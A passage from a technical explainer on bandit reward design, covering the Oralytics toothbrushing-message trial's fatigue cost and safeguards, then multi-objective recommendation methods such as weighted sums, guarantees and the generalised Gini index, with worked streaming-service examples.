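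The bandit applies these rules only approximately. It learns the cost by fitting a linear function of the user's state to the recorded rewards. A linear function can't reproduce a cost that jumps from 0 to 100 at a threshold, so the bandit applies some of the penalty to users just below the threshold and too little of it to some users above.

### Choosing the penalties by simulation

Trella and colleagues chose the sizes of the penalties by simulating the trial. They used brushing records from 13 people in an earlier study to fit a model for each person, which predicted whether that person would brush and, if so, how well. The earlier study had sent no messages, so the team had to assume how much a message would help. For each simulated user, they made the effect of a message about as large as the effects of other influences on that user's brushing, such as the time of day. They also assumed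 that a message could never make the next brushing session worse.

The team also had to make assumptions about how fatigue works. If a simulated user's message average exceeds 0.8, or if it exceeds 0.5 and her brushing average exceeds 111, the effect of every message is multiplied by a factor E for the next week. If she still meets either condition at the end of the week, the effect is multiplied by E again. Otherwise it recovers completely. The team tried E at 0.8, 0.5 and 0. At 0, messages have no effect until she recovers.

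Each simulated trial had 72 users, drawn with replacement from the 13 models, and 140 decisions per user. The team ran 100 trials for each combination of penalties and strength of fatigue. It judged the results by total brushing quality, Q, without subtracting the cost. It used both the average across users and the 25th percentile, which reflects how people with poor brushing habits fare.

Setting both penalties to zero gave the worst result at all three strengths of fatigue and on both criteria. The bandit without penalties learned directly from the quantity the team used to judge it, yet it did worse than bandits that learned from a distorted version of it. Rewarding Q alone makes a bandit optimize the brushing session right after the message, while the team counted all 140 sessions.

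The best penalties were generally higher when fatigue was stronger. When fatigue was mild, the average user did best with no extra penalty for good brushers, because the messages they missed would have helped more than the responsiveness they kept. The 25th-percentile user also did best without that penalty, since people at that level rarely brushed well enough for it to apply. The team planned to set both penalties at 100, as a compromise across the two criteria and the three strengths of fatigue, and to reconsider them when it had more data.

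A serious weakness of this evidence is that the simulated users tire of messages under exactly the conditions that trigger the cost, with the same averages and thresholds. The simulations show that a cost helps when the designer has guessed the fatigue rule correctly, but they can't show whether real people follow that rule. The team had no data on responses to messages, so it could not yet have fitted a rule, but it could have tested the cost on simulated users who tire at a different threshold, more gradually, or not at all. For users who never tire, the cost could only do harm, because it would hold back messages that are never harmful in the simulation.

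### The trial of 2023–2024

After a small pilot, the main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analyse 72 of them, because an engineering fault spoiled the data of the other seven. The deployed reward was again Q − C, with the same two-part cost. The bandit updated its model every Sunday.

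The trial also had protections that didn't depend on the reward. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the probability of sending a message always stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. The randomness was mainly for later statistical analysis, but the upper limit also restrained the number of messages. An alarm alerted the developers if, over seven days, anyone got a message at every decision or got none. MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use, rewarded its bandit for engagement without subtracting a cost, and relied on similar limits and alarms.

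If the thresholds were still 111, 0.5 and 0.8, the cost can't have applied often. Recent brushing averaged about 100 seconds at the upper quartile, and the recent share of messages was about 45%. The first penalty needs higher values of both, so it could have applied to fewer than a quarter of decisions. The second needs a share above 80%, which someone whose chance of a message never exceeds 80% would reach only by luck. The trial therefore contains little evidence about people who get very many messages, which the cost was meant to prevent. The cost may have helped keep the number down, or the bandit may have estimated that messages had little effect. Everyone in the trial had the same algorithm, so there is no comparison group without the cost.

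To check whether the bandit had learned anything, the team examined its estimates of a message's benefit in 16 situations. An estimate can drift upward by chance, so for each situation the team reran the trial 500 times in a simulator where messages had no effect in that situation, and checked whether the real estimates stood out from the simulated ones.

In some situations they did. The bandit learned that a message was worth sending in the evening to someone who had brushed poorly, had received messages on about 20% of recent occasions and hadn't opened the app the day before. It learned that a message was not worth sending in the morning to someone who had brushed for about 100 seconds on average, had received messages on about 45% of occasions and had opened the app. For a morning message to someone who had brushed poorly, had received messages on about 45% of occasions and hadn't opened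 the app, the estimated benefit rose during the trial, but the simulations produced similar rises by chance.

The first two results are what the designers would expect if messages help poor brushers most and become less effective with use. But the two situations differ in time of day, brushing, messages and app use, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue. The estimates also measure the benefit in the penalised reward, not in seconds of brushing.

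### What later papers add

The trial's main planned analysis asks whether sending a message improves the brushing that follows (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*). The paper on the deployed algorithm leaves that question to a separate publication, and the follow-up work of 2025 and 2026 covers the timing of messages. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) used the brushing times of 68 participants to study when a system should make its decisions. The evidence for the cost term therefore still comes from the simulations.

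The work on timing does show that messages often arrived after people had brushed, which affects the cost. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) divides the trial into half-day windows and reports that 34.3% of them included a message. The participant both got a message and brushed in 1,808 windows, and in 47.6% of these the brushing came first. The app had scheduled messages using the brushing times that people gave when they enrolled, and many people didn't keep to them.

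A late message can't improve a session that is already over, but it still raises the user's message average and may annoy her. It also makes messages look less effective than they are, since the bandit records that it sent one and that brushing didn't improve. Better timing would make more messages useful without increasing their number, whereas a higher cost would reduce late messages only by reducing all messages.

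The team is now testing that remedy in a randomised trial, in which Gullapalli and colleagues predict each person's brushing time from their history. The system schedules a message earlier when the prediction is less certain. Among the first 20 people to finish, 58.8% of brushing sessions came within three hours after the scheduled time, compared with 48.8% for the times participants had given. The registry entry reproduced in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a target of 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027.

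In this trial, the system decides whether to send each message by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no bandit controls the number of messages and the reward needs no cost term. The trial could also provide better evidence on fatigue than the first, because chance alone will give some people more messages than others in a given week, and the team could compare how they respond to the next message.

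### When a cost term is enough

A cost term doesn't have to equal η to produce good decisions. If the true later cost of a message is 30 seconds of brushing and the designer charges 100, the bandit will wrongly hold back messages that gain between 30 and 100 seconds but decide correctly about all the others. A rough cost is therefore adequate when most messages are clearly worth sending or clearly not, and when the later harm depends on something the system already records, such as the number of recent messages.

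It may also be the only practical choice when data are scarce. In the Oralytics trial, one person's brushing quality had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds across sessions. With 70 decisions to send a message and 70 not to, the 16σ²/δ² rule implies that an immediate effect would have to be about 30 seconds or more to be detected reliably from her data. Estimating how each message changes her response to later ones would take far more data than she will provide.

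A larger service can estimate the loss instead of guessing it. Suppose the streaming service randomly assigns subscribers to get more or fewer notifications, and finds that each extra notification raises the chance that a subscriber turns notifications off by 0.2 percentage points. If a subscriber who turns them off is active on 10 fewer days over the following year, the expected loss from each notification is 0.002 × 10 = 0.02 active days. The service should then send a notification that adds 0.05 active days and hold back one that adds 0.01.

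A fixed formula works less well when the later cost depends on factors the formula omits. At a user's last decision in the Oralytics trial, no later messages remain for the current one to make less effective, so η is zero, but the formula can still impose a penalty of 200. The true cost also depends on the system's future choices, because a subscriber's weaker response to messages matters little if the service was going to send few of them anyway.

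The Oralytics cost also can't be negative, so it can't reward a message for starting a lasting habit. If messages work only in a certain order, such as a lesson followed by a reminder, a cost based on the number of messages received can't capture the benefit. In these cases the system needs a model of how its actions change the user's later states, such as the one Maystre and colleagues built around listening habits at Spotify.

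## Combining the objectives of several stakeholders

A designer can express both the later harm from a message and the value of a return visit in terms of the outcome the operator wants, such as active days, and then add or subtract them. An impression for Show C's creator can't be converted this way, because no one can determine from data how much viewing is worth giving up to get her an audience. A designer who wants to count both viewing and the creator's exposure has to record them separately and choose a rule for trading them off.

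### Rewards with several entries

In a multi-objective bandit, each action yields a vector with one number per objective. The streaming service could record active days and new-creator exposure, which is 1 if an impression goes to a new creator's show and 0 otherwise.

| Show | Active days per impression | New-creator exposure per impression |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 1 |

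One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Show B dominates Show A, so the service can drop Show A without deciding how much exposure matters. Neither Show B nor Show C dominates the other, and together they form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. The service can also give Show C a share s of impressions and Show B the rest. The average vector is then (0.40 − 0.10s, s), and no option dominates any of these mixes.

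Improving one objective can also improve another. Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, notes that making a playlist more musically coherent has sometimes made its recommendations more accurate. Conflicts are more common between the objectives of different parties. On a hotel-booking site, guests want a suitable room at a good price, property owners want to appear in front of likely guests, and the site may earn more commission from slightly more expensive hotels. Owners who get too little exposure may leave the site, so giving them enough can also serve the site's long-term interest.

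Domination rules out only the options that are worse than another option for at least one stakeholder and better for none. Choosing among the rest takes a value judgement, and each common rule builds in a different one.

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D

For the streaming service, this could be active days plus w times exposure. Show B then scores 0.40 and Show C scores 0.30 + w, so C overtakes B once w exceeds 0.10. The weight is an exchange rate, with one impression for a new creator worth w active days. If the weight is fixed, the creator's millionth impression counts as much as her first.

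If w is 0.09, a bandit that has learned the averages assigns every impression to Show B. If w is 0.11, it assigns them all to Show C and loses 100 active days per 1,000 impressions. No weight makes it assign Show C a tenth of impressions, because at exactly 0.10 every split earns the same reward. Small changes elsewhere can also flip the policy. With w at 0.09, the bandit switches entirely to Show C if Show B's average falls from 0.40 to 0.38.

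The switch is less abrupt when subscribers differ. Suppose Show B's advantage over Show C is spread evenly across subscribers from 0 to 0.20 active days, with the same average of 0.10. A contextual bandit with w at 0.02 would show C to the 10% of subscribers for whom B's advantage is smallest, and raising w to 0.10 would increase that share to 50%.

Expedia has tried a weighted sum with three stakeholders. Nguyen, Dines and Krasnodebski (2017), in *A Multi-Objective Learning to re-Rank Approach to Optimize Online Marketplaces*, score each hotel as

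log u + α log p + β log(m/p)

where u is the predicted chance that the consumer wants the hotel, p is its price and m is Expedia's commission. The terms represent the consumer, the hotel and Expedia. If α and β are both 1, the sum equals log(u × m), so the ranking simply maximises expected commission.

The team tested two ways of setting β on 1.5 million hotel searches from 2016. Compared with Expedia's ranking for consumers alone, both raised by 16.7% a measure of how well the ranking favoured high-commission hotels. The same measure for clicks and bookings fell by 8.7% with one method and 5.9% with the other. These results come from the data the team used for training, so they may be too favourable. The formula also represents hotels only by price, but a hotel that never appears near the top gains nothing from charging more.

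Maximizing a weighted sum can exclude an undominated option whatever the weights. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) gives an example of three arms with average rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another. With weights v and 1 − v, the arms score v, 1 − v and 0.4. Either v or 1 − v is always at least 0.5, so the balanced arm never has the highest score. If the operator later needs a single arm that achieves at least 0.3 on both objectives, only the balanced arm qualifies, and a bandit trained on a weighted sum may have little data about it.

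### Minimum guarantees

An operator can instead maximise one objective and set minimum levels for the others:

maximise x₁ subject to xⱼ ≥ γⱼ for every other objective j

Suppose the service guarantees Show C 10% of impressions. Average active days per impression fall from 0.40 to 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.39. The service therefore loses 0.01 active days per impression and gains 0.10 units of exposure, a loss of 0.10 active days per unit. This equals the weight at which Show C overtook Show B.

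A weight sets how many active days the service will give up for exposure, so a show's share of impressions can change with circumstances, even from nothing to everything. Under a guarantee, the share stays fixed and the loss of active days varies instead. If Show B improved to 0.60 active days per impression, Show C would still get its 10%, but the guarantee would reduce active days per impression by 0.03 instead of 0.01.

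Using context can greatly reduce the active days lost to a guarantee. If Show B's advantage varies evenly from 0 to 0.20 across subscribers, the service can meet the 10% guarantee by showing Show C to those for whom the advantage is below 0.02. They lose 0.01 active days each on average, which is 0.001 per impression across all impressions, a tenth of the loss if the service picked subscribers at random. The bandit can find these subscribers by raising w until Show C gets its share, which happens here at w = 0.02. The operator thus chooses the share, and the system computes the weight needed to reach it.

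The simplest way to guarantee each arm a minimum share of pulls is to reserve slots for it. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) describes an algorithm that reserves certain slots in a repeating cycle and uses a UCB rule to choose the arm in the others. If each of two arms must get at least a quarter of the pulls, the algorithm might reserve the first of every four slots for one arm and the third for the other. Without the reserved slots, UCB would hardly ever return to an arm that looked poor.

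*Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) guarantees each arm a minimum fraction of choices at every point in time, not just by the end. It measures regret against the best policy that meets these guarantees. By this measure, when UCB makes the remaining choices, total regret stops growing once the system has run for long enough. If every arm has a guaranteed share, the guaranteed choices also supply data about every arm, so the bandit needs little extra exploration. Ordinary regret keeps growing for as long as the guarantee lasts, by 0.01 active days per impression in the streaming example.

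A guarantee treats exposure as essential up to the minimum and worthless beyond it, which suits a contractual promise. Jannach mentions job sites that may have to give every paid advertisement a minimum number of relevant impressions. Without the relevance requirement, a system could meet the promise by showing a nursing vacancy to accountants. Guarantees can also be impossible to meet together. A minimum of 1% of impressions for each of 200 new shows would require twice as many impressions as the service has. The service also could not guarantee both at least 0.35 active days per impression and at least 60% exposure for Show C, because the first requirement limits Show C's share to 50%.

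Sometimes no single option meets the minimums but a mix does. If the service wants at least 0.35 active days and 30% exposure, Show B falls short on exposure and Show C on active days, but any mix that gives Show C 30% to 50% of impressions meets both. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) gives a case where a single action meets the minimum but a mix does better. Three actions have average rewards of (0, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25), and the aim is to maximise the second entry while keeping the first at 0.25 or more. The best single action is the third, with 0.25 on the second entry. Choosing each of the other two half the time gives (0.25, 0.5), which doubles the second entry and still meets the minimum.

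### Guarantees in Amazon's experiments

Amazon uses minimums to decide which product changes to launch. *TSMOO* (Kalagarla, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that compare up to 40 versions of a product at once. A bandit moves traffic towards promising versions for about two weeks, then an ordinary A/B test compares the best ones with the existing version for about four weeks. The goal is to maximise one metric, such as revenue, while the others, such as engagement and satisfaction, need only a sufficient probability of improvement.

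Their algorithm adapts Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible effect for every version on every metric, discards the versions whose draws miss any minimum, and picks the remaining version with the highest draw on the main metric. Half the time, it repeats the draw until it gets a different version and uses that one, so that close competitors keep receiving traffic. If no version meets every minimum, it favours those that fall short by the least. The live system turns the resulting probabilities into each day's traffic shares.

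The team tested the algorithm in simulations that replayed patterns from past experiments. A "novelty effect" is a short-lived early change in behaviour caused by curiosity.

| Method | Success with several good versions | Success with novelty effects |
|---|---|---|
| TSMOO | 93–94% | 63–66% |
| Thompson sampling on one metric | 85–90% | 53–58% |
| Elimination using all metrics | 89–94% | 49–62% |

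The elimination method removes a version after poor early results, so it collects no data that could show a later recovery. Most of TSMOO's advantage over elimination appears under novelty effects, which suggests that continuing to test every version matters more than how the algorithm combines metrics.

How well a minimum protects a secondary stakeholder also depends on its strictness. The team's example requires a 66% probability that the effect is positive. With a weak prior and a large test, a version passes if its measured effect is at least about 0.41 standard errors above zero. A version with no real effect would pass about 34% of the time on each metric. This may be adequate for choosing what to examine further, but it gives the stakeholder little protection against harm.

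### Strict priority orders

A lexicographic rule ranks the objectives in order of priority. It keeps the options that maximise x₁, then keeps those among them with the highest x₂, and so on. The service always shows B if it ranks active days first, and always shows C if it ranks exposure first.

Under a strict priority order, no gain on a lower objective can justify any loss on a higher one. That is reasonable when the higher objective is a firm requirement, such as keeping adult titles away from children. It is harder to defend when the higher objective is active days, because the service would refuse a new creator a large audience to avoid losing a single day of viewing.

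The lower-priority objective also rarely has any influence, because two estimated averages almost never tie exactly. Designers can allow a tolerance, so that options close to the best count as equal. With a tolerance of 0.05 active days, only Show B remains and exposure still has no effect. With a tolerance of 0.12, Show C also remains and is chosen because it does better on exposure. The tolerance therefore acts as a hidden weight on exposure, and the policy switches from Show B to Show C when it passes 0.10.

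### The generalised Gini index

Another family of rules gives priority to whichever objective is doing worst. The generalised Gini index sorts the entries from lowest to highest before applying the weights:

G(x) = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + w_D x₍D₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_D > 0

Here x₍₁₎ is the lowest entry and x₍D₎ the highest. The largest weight always goes to the worst-served objective, whichever that happens to be.

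With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the arm (1, 0) scores 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and (0, 1) scores the same. The balanced arm scores 0.4, so it is the best single choice, although no weighted sum of the objectives would rank it first. With two objectives, the index equals their average minus (w₁ − w₂)/2 times the difference between them, and for these weights that factor is 1/6. Moving reward from the better-served objective to the worse-served one therefore raises the score, as long as it doesn't reverse their order.

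An even mix of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an average vector of (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.5. This is higher than the score of any single arm, and the mix also dominates the balanced arm. Randomising helps because each arm does well on the objective where the other does badly.

Mixing arms offers no such gain under a fixed weighted sum, because the mix's score is the average of its arms' scores and can't be higher than the best of them. With equal weights, (1, 0), (0, 1) and their even mix all score 0.5.

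Mixing helps only if the service averages the vectors before applying the index. If it scores each recommendation separately and then averages the scores, the mix gets only 1/3 and the balanced arm wins. Choosing between these calculations means deciding what fairness requires. Averaging first allows the service to please the subscriber on Monday and the creator on Tuesday, while scoring separately favours recommendations that each partly satisfy both.

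The objectives must also be on comparable scales, because the index depends on which one is lowest, and active days and exposure have different units. Suppose the service divides active days by Show B's 0.40, so that the vectors become (1, 0) for B and (0.75, 1) for C. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the index is highest when Show C gets every impression. If the service instead counts Show A's 0.24 active days as 0 and Show B's 0.40 as 1, Show C's vector becomes (0.375, 1), and the best mix gives it about 62% of impressions. Both scales look reasonable, but they lead to very different policies. A designer who uses the index to avoid choosing an exchange rate between the objectives therefore still chooses one when setting the scales.

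### Learning a mix, and Spotify's version

Because the best policy may be a mix of arms, the bandit has to learn a probability for each one. *Multi-objective Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2017) does this with online gradient descent. The algorithm picks an arm at random according to the current probabilities and updates its estimate of that arm's vector. It then calculates how the index of the overall average would change if each arm became slightly more likely. It shifts the probabilities in the direction that improves the index, while still exploring enough to keep learning about every arm.

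Suppose the three arms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the estimates are already accurate, and the current probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average vector is (0.58, 0.38). The second objective has the lower average, so it gets a weight of 2/3 and the first gets 1/3. With these weights, the arms are worth 1/3, 2/3 and 0.4, and the algorithm makes (0, 1) more likely. Once the second objective overtakes the first, the weights swap and the algorithm favours (1, 0). Repeated small steps bring it close to an even mix of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

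The paper states the problem in terms of costs, so it gives the largest weight to the highest cost. Regret is the difference between the index of the average costs and the lowest index any mix could achieve. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so 100 times as many rounds reduce it to about a tenth. The team tested the algorithm on artificial data and on an electric battery, where the aim was to spread use across the cells so that they wear out at similar rates. The battery suits this method because wear in one cell is directly comparable with wear in another.

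In 2020, Spotify extended this approach to contextual bandits for recommending playlists. Its patent, *Systems and methods for selecting content using a multiple objective, multi-arm bandit* (2023), describes the system, in which each playlist is an arm. The context includes the listener's tastes and past behaviour, features of the playlist, how well the two match, and the time of day. A linear model predicts one reward for each objective from these features. The system combines the predictions with the generalised Gini index, which gives the lowest reward the largest weight, and picks a playlist at random according to the resulting probabilities.

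The objectives for listeners are clicks on playlists, time spent streaming and the number of songs played. For artists and the platform, the patent describes a diversity objective (the percentage of tracks whose main artist is not male) and a promotion objective for niche artists whom the platform wants to support. In a random sample of streaming data, the listener objectives had strong positive correlations with one another and weak negative correlations with diversity and promotion. Maximising listening would therefore tend to reduce diversity and promotion, but because the correlations are weak, many playlists should do reasonably well on both sets of objectives.

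Spotify's researchers tested the algorithm on simulated data and large-scale listening data, and found that it learned better policies across the objectives than the methods they compared it with. These experiments can show that an algorithm balances a given list of objectives well, but not that the list and the weights reflect what listeners and artists are owed.

The number of objectives representing each stakeholder affects the balance between them. Suppose there are three listener objectives and one for diversity, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 assigned in order from the worst-performing objective to the best. If the listener objectives rise and fall together, they have a combined weight of 0.9 when they are doing worse than diversity, but diversity has a weight of only 0.4 when it is doing worse. Listeners get more protection than artists simply because the service measures listeners'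 interests in three ways.

*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a later Spotify system that also uses contextual bandits to balance the home page, but for the listener's benefit. The system learns the mix of content types, such as music and podcasts, that each person wants at a given time and on a given device. In live tests, engagement with the home page rose, particularly for less-represented types such as podcasts. Giving these types more room also served listeners, so the system didn't need to trade one party's interests against another's.

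### Fairness among objectives and among people

A rule that treats objectives evenly may still favor some people over others. Suppose the service has 20 new creators and guarantees them 10% of impressions as a group. It could meet the guarantee, and score well on the exposure objective, by giving the whole 10% to Show C and nothing to the other 19 creators.

To protect individual creators, the service needs a separate objective for each one. *Contextual bandits with concave rewards, and an application to fair ranking* (2022) does this for ranked lists. With m items, it uses m + 1 objectives, one for each item's exposure and one for user satisfaction. When the generalised Gini index gives the largest weight to the lowest-valued of these objectives, it usually favours a particular neglected item.

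The same problem arises among subscribers. A policy that suits drama fans and neglects comedy fans can have a high average reward. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) promises each person or group a fraction Cᵢ of the best average reward that it could get, Aᵢ*. The fairness regret in one round is the sum of the shortfalls:

Σᵢ max(0, CᵢAᵢ* − reward of i under the policy)

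If comedy fans could average at most 0.50 active days per impression and the service promises them 60% of that, they should get at least 0.30. A policy that gives them 0.25 has a shortfall of 0.05, however well it serves drama fans. Because the promise is relative to each group's best result, the service doesn't have to give every group the same reward, but groups that are hard to please get a lower absolute minimum.

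Whether a fairness score concerns people therefore depends on what the entries measure. In *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, Guan and Xu (2026) calculate the same fairness measure on two datasets. It compares the lowest entry of the chosen arm with the highest such entry among all the arms. In KuaiRec, the arms are videos and the entries are viewing by 26 groups of users, so a low entry means that the video serves one group poorly. In a public dataset of Spotify tracks, the arms are musical genres and the entries are popularity, danceability, energy, loudness, acousticness and valence (how cheerful the music sounds), so a low entry is not unfair to anyone.

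### Whether more objectives slow down learning

More objectives give the bandit more to learn, but how much harder the task becomes depends on how we measure success. One common measure, Pareto regret, adds up the Pareto gaps of the arms the bandit chose. An arm's Pareto gap is the largest amount by which some other arm beats it on every objective at once. In the streaming example, Shows B and C have gaps of zero. Show A's gap is 0.06, because Show C beats it by 0.06 active days and by even more on exposure. Show B beats Show A by 0.16 active days but offers no more exposure, so it doesn't affect Show A's gap.

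Guan and Xu prove that Pareto regret need be no worse than regret with a single objective. Their upper limit grows like

K log T / g

where K is the number of arms. For each objective, they take the difference between the best arm and the runner-up, and g is the largest of these differences. If the difference is 0.001 on one objective and 1 on another, only the easy objective matters. They also prove that no reliable algorithm can improve on this rate for all problems of this kind.

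The algorithm relies on the best arm on any one objective being undominated, ties aside. In each round, it compares the two arms with the highest upper confidence bounds on each objective. It then picks the objective with the most uncertainty and samples the more uncertain of that objective's two arms. Once one arm is clearly ahead on some objective, the algorithm chooses that arm permanently.

In the streaming example, it would choose Show C. The shows differ by a full unit on exposure, so C's lead on exposure becomes clear long before B's lead of 0.10 on active days. Pareto regret would stay at zero from then on, while the service lost 100 active days per 1,000 impressions compared with Show B. The new creator would be favoured over subscribers because exposure is the easiest objective to learn. Any point on the Pareto front counts as a success under Pareto regret, so learning is no harder.

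The experiments show the same limitation. On one group of Spotify track data, the algorithm's Pareto regret after a million choices was about 3, compared with 338 for the next-best method. On another group, it again had the lowest Pareto regret, but its fairness regret was about 223,000, compared with 125,000 for a bandit using a range of weighted sums. In three other groups, two of them from KuaiRec, it had the lowest regret on both measures. Guan and Xu suggest that fairness may be a difficulty that single-objective bandits don't have.

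Elahi and colleagues, in their information-theoretic paper, study a stricter measure that counts every choice of a dominated arm, however small the gap. To do well, the bandit has to learn which arms belong on the Pareto front. They analyse a form of Thompson sampling that draws one plausible version of the world, picks at random from that version's Pareto front, and chooses any arm at random on a shrinking share of visits. The expected number of dominated choices is at most

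(2 + 2H/κ)√T

where H measures the initial uncertainty about the front and κ measures how easily the rewards distinguish one possible front from another.

In one of their examples, one arm has a known reward of 0.5 on both objectives, and another has an average reward of either 0.5 + δ or 0.5 − δ on both. Here κ = 2δ². If the two possibilities are equally likely at the start and δ is 0.1, the limit is about 71,000 dominated choices out of a million. Halving δ raises the limit to about 279,000. They also prove that when possible fronts are hard enough to tell apart, no algorithm can avoid a large number of dominated choices over a given period.

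Finding one undominated arm can therefore be much easier than mapping the whole front. If the operator has already chosen a weight or a guarantee, the bandit needs to learn only enough to apply it. An operator who wants to see the available trade-offs before deciding needs more exploration. For the streaming service, that means showing Show C often enough to learn that each impression for the new creator reduces active days by 0.10.

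## Setting the weights, by hand and from data

A service that scores recommendations with a weighted sum needs someone to choose the weights. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, report that employees usually do this by hand, relying on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement, with few guidelines.

### Choosing weights by hand

Signals come in different units and occur at very different rates, so a team has to put them on comparable scales before weighting them. If a reward added clicks and minutes watched, a 40-minute play would count as much as 40 clicks. One remedy is to divide each signal by its average. The streaming service could do this with the clicks and second-episode plays from the earlier example. It could then compare a click-heavy weighting (0.8 on clicks, 0.2 on second episodes) with an episode-heavy one (0.4 on clicks, 0.6 on second episodes).

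| Show | Clicks ÷ average | Second-episode plays ÷ average | Click-heavy score | Episode-heavy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.44 | 0.52 | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.96 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The click-heavy weighting favours Show A, and the episode-heavy one favours Show B, which adds the most active days. Without the scaling, both would favour Show A, because clicks are more than three times as common as second-episode plays. The service should also keep the averages fixed, because recalculating them every week would change the effective weights without anyone deciding to do so.

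Weights such as 0.4 and 0.6 are hard to judge, so it helps to translate them into exchange rates between events. One second-episode play is worth about 5.4 clicks under the episode-heavy weighting and 0.9 clicks under the click-heavy one. Few people at the service would agree with the second rate, which treats playing another episode as a weaker sign of interest than clicking on a picture.

To weight a negative signal such as a hide, the team can ask how many clicks it cancels. Suppose that in 1,000 impressions Show A gets 120 clicks and 12 hides, while Show B gets 80 clicks and 2 hides. Show A scores higher, 84 to 74, if a hide cancels three clicks, but Show B scores higher, 70 to 60, if it cancels five. Facebook once counted any emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, and its internal research later linked that choice to misinformation.

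The team then tries a range of weights and measures the results. For example, it could vary w, the weight on exposure for new creators. Suppose again that Show B's advantage over Show C is spread evenly across subscribers, from 0 to 0.20 active days.

| w | Show C's share of impressions | Active days per 1,000 impressions | Active days lost per 100 impressions gained, compared with the row above |
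|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 400 | – |
| 0.02 | 10% | 399 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 394 | 3.5 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 375 | 7.5 |
| 0.20 | 100% | 300 | 15 |

The first impressions given to the new creator reduce viewing very little, and later ones reduce it much more. A named person who is accountable for both subscribers and creators should pick the row. An engineer who tunes w to maximize active days will always set it to zero.

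The live-streaming service Twitch follows a similar procedure. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (Gu, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that uses a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of five actions: a short watch, a long watch, a chat message, a follow and a purchase. The team picked candidate weights in offline tests, then chose the final ones through repeated A/B tests on business metrics and guardrails (metrics that a change must not harm).

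Dedicated viewers supply about four times as much of Twitch's training data as newer and less frequent viewers, so the predictions mostly reflect how dedicated viewers behave. The team therefore gave each group its own weights. For newer viewers, almost all the weight goes to short watches, while for dedicated viewers the team balances all five actions. In a 14-day test against a single set of weights for everyone, the number of newer viewers active each day rose by 0.15%, and their long watches rose by 0.25%. Nothing changed significantly for dedicated viewers or for the audience as a whole. These figures are for the best weights the team tried, so they may slightly overstate the gain.

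Gu and colleagues call automating this work an open challenge. Testing every combination of weights is infeasible, since nine signals with five candidate weights each would give almost two million.

### Value, gaming and noise

Milli and colleagues narrow the search by considering how well each signal tracks what users value on reflection, how easily producers can manipulate it, and how noisy the predictions of it are. In their model, one user chooses between two producers, whose items differ in value. For signal j, the predicted engagement with item i is

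yⱼ(i) = v(i) + bⱼ(i) + ξⱼ(i) + eⱼ(i)

Here v is the item's value to the user, and b is a bias specific to the signal, such as a habit of clicking on lurid pictures. The prediction error is ξ, and e is the producer's effort to attract that kind of engagement, for example by writing a clickbait headline. The system ranks the item with the higher weighted sum first.

A signal's value-faithfulness, VFⱼ, is the expected gap between the predictions for the better and the worse item when neither producer games the signal. If σⱼ² is the variance of the prediction error, the weights that most often put the better item first follow the rule

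wⱼ ∝ VFⱼ / σⱼ²

Suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.1 and an error variance of 0.01, while likes have 0.3 and 0.09. Dividing faithfulness by error variance gives 10 for clicks and 3.3 for likes, so clicks get a weight of 0.75 and likes get 0.25, even though likes are three times as faithful. These weights rank the better item first 84% of the time. Weighting by faithfulness alone would give clicks 0.25 and likes 0.75, and would rank the better item first 78% of the time.

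Signals that accurately reflect long-term value are often noisy because few people provide them. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025), the settings where users state their preferences are often the most accurate evidence of that value, but only a fraction of users adopt them.

Gaming doesn't appear in the rule for the best weights, which may seem odd. Both producers in the model face the same costs and gain equally from ranking first, so they make the same effort:

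eⱼ = f × wⱼ / Aⱼ

where Aⱼ measures how costly the signal is to manipulate and f measures how likely a small change in score is to change the ranking. The two efforts cancel out. The user gets the same ranking as if neither producer had tried, but both have paid for it. Doubling Aⱼ halves the money wasted on that signal, so producers are better off when the system favours signals that are hard to manipulate. Noise affects them less predictably. They waste little effort when the ranking is almost random, and also when it is so accurate that a bit more effort wouldn't change the order.

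The cancelling depends on producers being equally good at gaming and on gaming leaving an item's value unchanged. If Show A's creator is better than others at making misleading pictures, or pays for them out of the script budget, subscribers lose too. A designer who cares only about users should then also put less weight on signals that are easy to game.

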